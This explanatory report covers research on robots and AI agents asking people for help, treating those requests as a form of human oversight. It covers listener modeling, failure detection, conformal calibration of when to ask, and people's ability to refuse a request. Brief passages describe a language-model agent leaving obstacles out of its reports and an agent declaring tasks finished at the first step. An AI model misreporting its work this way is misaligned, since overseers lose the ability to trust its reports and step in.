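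Both novices and experts reported a lower workload when they found a request clear. Novices reported a higher workload than experts, averaging 47.4 against 37.7 on a standard questionnaire that covers things like mental effort and frustration.

### Requests written by language models

The speakers knew what information their listeners might lack, but novices still succeeded much less often than experts. Ekpo and colleagues tried the same thing with three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote one request for each of the game's eight scenes, and 70 people made 560 attempts to follow them. Experts succeeded 73.9% of the time and novices 57.5%, a gap of 16.4 points, which is almost the same as for the matched human requests.

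Novices did better with the models' requests than with the human ones in all four tasks. In the parts task, their success rate was about 63% with the models' requests and 46% with the human ones. However, the researchers collected the two sets of results separately and the participants may have differed, so this does not show that the models are better writers. The study also did not test how well a model could adapt if told it was writing for a novice.

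### Choosing a request with S1 and S2

The 2026 study also used its 321 matched requests to test adapted versions of S1 and S2. For each of the eight scenes, these versions chose one human-written request instead of composing a sentence, and they did not use G3. The researchers then looked up how listeners had done with the chosen request. The adapted S2 learned from listeners' results but had no data on whether a listener was an expert or a novice.

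Across eight scenes, experts succeeded with seven of S1's choices (87.5%) and novices with two (25.0%). Both groups succeeded with five of S2's choices (62.5%). Most of the 321 requests had only one attempt by an expert and one by a novice, so a different player in a single scene could have changed a result by 12.5 percentage points. The sample is far too small to say which method is better.

Although experts and novices scored equally with S2, their results differed in two of the eight scenes, where only one group succeeded. Both groups succeeded in four of the others and failed in two. S2 closed the gap partly by choosing requests that worked less well for experts, which a robot's designer might not want. The mix of people in the data may also have influenced its choices. Novices made 937 of the 1,302 attempts, so a model that learned from all of them would have a "general" listener based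 mostly on novices.

An alternative is to give the speaker a separate model for each kind of listener. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) does this with artificial speakers and listeners that look at the same images. The listener knows only one subject area, while the speaker knows several. Before settling on a description, the speaker simulates that particular listener to predict how it will respond, and adjusts the wording. Ekpo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that modeling a listener's knowledge can improve communication, though it had no human listeners. The speaker also knows in advance which kind of listener it has. A robot calling out to whoever is nearby would have to find that out first, and the furniture robots could not even answer a question.

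## Requests for help as a form of human oversight

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* is about getting stopped robots working again and makes no argument about AI safety. Tellex's comments at the time were also practical. She told Polhemus that if a robot could say what it needed, "a person could just follow the instructions, as if they were helping another person." She has since started a blog, *What to Tell the Robot*. On its *Substack* page, her group at Brown, the Humans to Robots Lab, describes the blog as a place to discuss technology, safety and how to build an intelligent robot, but gives no view there on the risks of AI.

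Other researchers connected requests for help with safety. In *Learning When and What to Ask*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) cited the 2014 paper and argued that a reliable agent should consult people when it does not know enough to make a sound decision. In their conference slides for the 2022 revision, *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, they said that agents built to solve tasks alone offer ordinary users limited safety, because users have no natural way to step in before a catastrophic mistake. An agent that asks for help shows users its limits and lets people with no training in machine learning influence what it does.

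Their experiment tested only whether asking for help makes an agent more capable. A simulated agent searched for objects in models of buildings, and it could ask for a description of its surroundings, a fuller description of the goal, or an easier task to do first. In buildings it had never seen, it succeeded 3.0% of the time without help and 19.8% with help. The helper was also a program, and the experiment did not measure whether a person could have prevented harm.

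Requests like these keep people in charge only if the robot notices that something is wrong, knows the right remedy, and asks at the right time. The person must also be able to question or refuse the request.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The furniture robots ask for help only when the motion-capture system shows that a condition in the plan is false. The 2015 journal article lists two problems that the robots could not detect this way, possible hardware damage and software stuck in an endless loop. During the live study, experimenters stepped in 19 times for possible damage and 15 times for a loop. They also restarted crashed software five times.

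The trials lasted four hours, so the experimenters rescued the robots about once every six minutes. The robots made 102 requests for help. If none of the rescues overlapped with a request, the robots asked for help on 102 of the 141 occasions when they needed it, or 72%.

The failures that the robots' checks missed included the most urgent ones. A robot whose arm is pressing against something it might break needs help immediately, unlike one that is missing a table leg, but every condition it checks may remain true until the damage happens. A program stuck in a loop may never reach the check at the end of its step.

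Engineers could catch many of these cases with a time limit for each step and a limit on how hard the arm can push. But each check catches only problems that someone anticipated. In the live study, experimenters who knew the robots handled the rest, although the work was meant to let robots recover without such a person nearby.

People's behavior can also alert a robot to a mistake. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a system that detects people's involuntary reactions to an error and combines them with what the robot is doing and any errors people report. In a study with 28 participants, the system managed errors reliably across different tasks. This could help when an arm is visibly about to hit something, but only if someone is watching. The participants in the furniture study were busy with their own task and would have given the robots few reactions to detect.

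### Knowing the right remedy

When the furniture robots notice a failure, they ask for an action without explaining the fault. Suppose a leg keeps falling because one of the gripper's rubber bands has snapped. The system detects only that the robot isn't holding the leg, so it asks a person to hand the leg over. The person does so, the leg falls again, and the robot may repeat the request. The helper has done what was asked but won't know the gripper is broken unless they happen to look at it.

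Inverse semantics can make this kind of mistake worse. S2 scores a sentence by the chance that the listener will carry out the action the robot has already chosen. If that action is wrong, a better listener model makes the person more likely to do the wrong thing. A sentence would not score higher for helping the person see the mistake.

Some robots explain their failures instead. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied a robot that picked up and moved household objects, and tested which explanations helped people who were not robotics experts. The best explanations described both the circumstances of the failure and what the robot had done before it, and people who read them were better at identifying what had gone wrong and what would fix it. The researchers also trained a neural network to write such explanations, which worked about as well as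 the hand-written ones, even in an office absent from its training data.

A helper who hears "I tried to pick up the white leg, but a black leg is in the way" can look at the legs and check whether that is true. They might also find a better solution than the robot's own. But the explanation makes the message longer, and it may not be worth the time for someone who only has to hand over a table leg. Explanations also may not help everyone equally. Ekpo and colleagues cite a study in which the effect of explanations varied with how familiar people said they were with the task.

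The furniture robots could have given a partial explanation with little extra work. The system has already identified which condition is false before it chooses a remedy, so the robot could say "I should be holding the white leg, but I'm not" before asking for it. That would let a person catch an error in the robot's model of the room, such as when the leg is in the gripper after all. It would not reveal a broken gripper, because the system doesn't check for the cause of the failure. If the robot has misread the scene, it may also give a wrong explanation that sounds convincing.

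### Asking at the right time

The furniture robots ask for help whenever they detect a failure, without considering how confident they are or how serious a mistake would be. This works when a robot drops a table leg, because a person can fix the problem afterward. If a robot is unsure about an irreversible action, it needs to ask before acting.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) presents a method for this that uses a language model as the robot's planner. If the robot is told to put a bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the planner lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. Language models often give high probabilities to wrong answers, so the researchers calibrate the probabilities before the robot uses them, with a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

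They collect n practice situations in which they know the right step, and record the probability that the planner gave to that step in each one. They also choose an acceptable error rate, ε. The cutoff is then the k-th highest of the recorded probabilities, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

With 99 practice situations and an error rate of 10%, k is 90, so the cutoff is the 90th highest probability. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the cutoff. It acts if only one option is left and asks a person to choose if there are several.

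Suppose the cutoff is 0.2. If the planner gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl is left, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

If the new situation is of the same kind as the 99 practice ones, the probability assigned to its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. It reaches the cutoff at 90 of those ranks, so the set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. As long as people choose correctly when the robot asks, the robot will take the right step at least that often.

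That guarantee is stronger than any the furniture robots could provide, but it holds only on average. In up to 10% of situations, the right option may be missing, and the robot may then act on a wrong one without telling anyone. Every mistake also counts equally toward the error rate, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or fetches the wrong cup. A designer who wants to give some mistakes more weight would have to add that separately.

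The guarantee also depends on the robot meeting the same kinds of situations in use as it did during practice, which is hard to ensure in somebody's home. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked on this problem for robots that learn by copying an expert. Their method keeps adjusting the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty, using whatever feedback the expert gives during the task. When the expert's preferences changed, the robot asked for help more often than with the comparison methods and learned the new behavior sooner.

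The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives some idea of how much the timing of requests matters. They compared their agent with one that made the same average number of each kind of request, but at moments chosen mostly at random. In unfamiliar buildings, the agent that had learned when to ask succeeded 19.8% of the time, while the other succeeded 12.7% of the time.

How often an agent asks for help also depends on how heavily its designers penalize requests. Nguyen and colleagues slightly penalized every action, including requests. With a lower penalty, the agent asked for more intermediate tasks and succeeded more often. When they raised the penalty to 0.5, it declared every task finished at the first step and failed them all. A very low penalty is also a problem, because the volunteers who drove Fong's robot in 2003 stopped cooperating when it asked too much.

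Researchers now study the same question in software agents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models refrain from acting when they should, and it cites another benchmark, HiL-Bench, that tests whether they ask for help when they should.

A missing file can stop a software agent much as a missing table leg stops a furniture robot. Unlike with the furniture robots, though, the person in charge may never hear about what is missing.

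The furniture robots would always report a missing leg, because their programmers wrote a rule that turns a failed condition into a request. A language model learns from training what to report, and it can leave out an obstacle, so the person reading the report has no reason to step in. A fixed check outside the model, like the one in the furniture system, would help wherever a program can test for the obstacle, such as a missing file.

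### Questioning or refusing a request

Telling a furniture robot that its request seemed wrong had no effect, because the robots could not answer questions. A person could refuse by letting the minute run out, but the robot could not distinguish a helper who thought the request was a bad idea from one who had left the room.

In 2014 Tellex told Polhemus that her group would "keep moving toward dialogue". Three years later, the group had a robot that asked questions, but this time the person made the request and the robot had to work out what they wanted. In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues had people use speech and pointing to ask a Baxter robot for one of the objects on a table. When the robot was unsure, it held its gripper over its best guess and asked, "this one?"

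In Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), Tellex said she wanted a robot that would show its confusion and ask, instead of handing over the wrong thing. She also told Digital Trends that it is very hard to get a robot from 90% accuracy to 99.9%. Asking for help lets an imperfect robot avoid some of the remaining mistakes.

The robot decides what to do by comparing the points it can expect from each action. It gets 10 for picking the right object and loses 12.5 for picking the wrong one, 6 for asking and 1 for waiting. Suppose there are two objects and the robot's best guess has probability p of being right. If it picks at once, it can expect 10p − 12.5(1 − p) points. If it asks, a truthful answer tells it which object to pick, so it can expect 10 − 6 = 4. The two are equal when p is about 0.73, so the robot should ask when it is less than about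 73% sure, leaving aside the option of waiting for more information. These numbers determine how heavily the robot weighs the person's time, and Whitney and colleagues tuned them in simulations and a small pilot study to make the robot fast and accurate.

In a study with 16 participants, this robot was more accurate than the two comparison systems when the objects were hard to tell apart, and faster than both when they were easy to tell apart. Overall, it was 25% faster and 2.1% more accurate than one of those systems. The gain in accuracy is small for a study of that size, but the robot at least gave people a chance to correct it before it acted.

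People could correct only the robot's choice of object. The robot recognized four words as "no" ("no", "nope", "other" and "not") and treated every word outside its short lists of answers, including "stop", as part of a description of the object. It could wait, ask or pick something up, and the interaction ended only when it picked something up. It also assumed that people answer truthfully, giving each yes or no a 99% chance of being right. If there were two markers and the person rejected one, the robot handed over the other without asking again, so someone who had changed their mind and wanted neither would still have received one.

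Participants also thought the robot understood more than it did. According to Brown University, they believed it could follow phrases like "on the left" and "closest to me", and that it might be tracking their eyes. It understood only object names, pointing and simple answers. Someone who said "the one on the left" and received the right object would have thought they had directed the robot, when it had ignored those words and guessed correctly. They would then likely check the robot less carefully the next time and rely on corrections it cannot understand.
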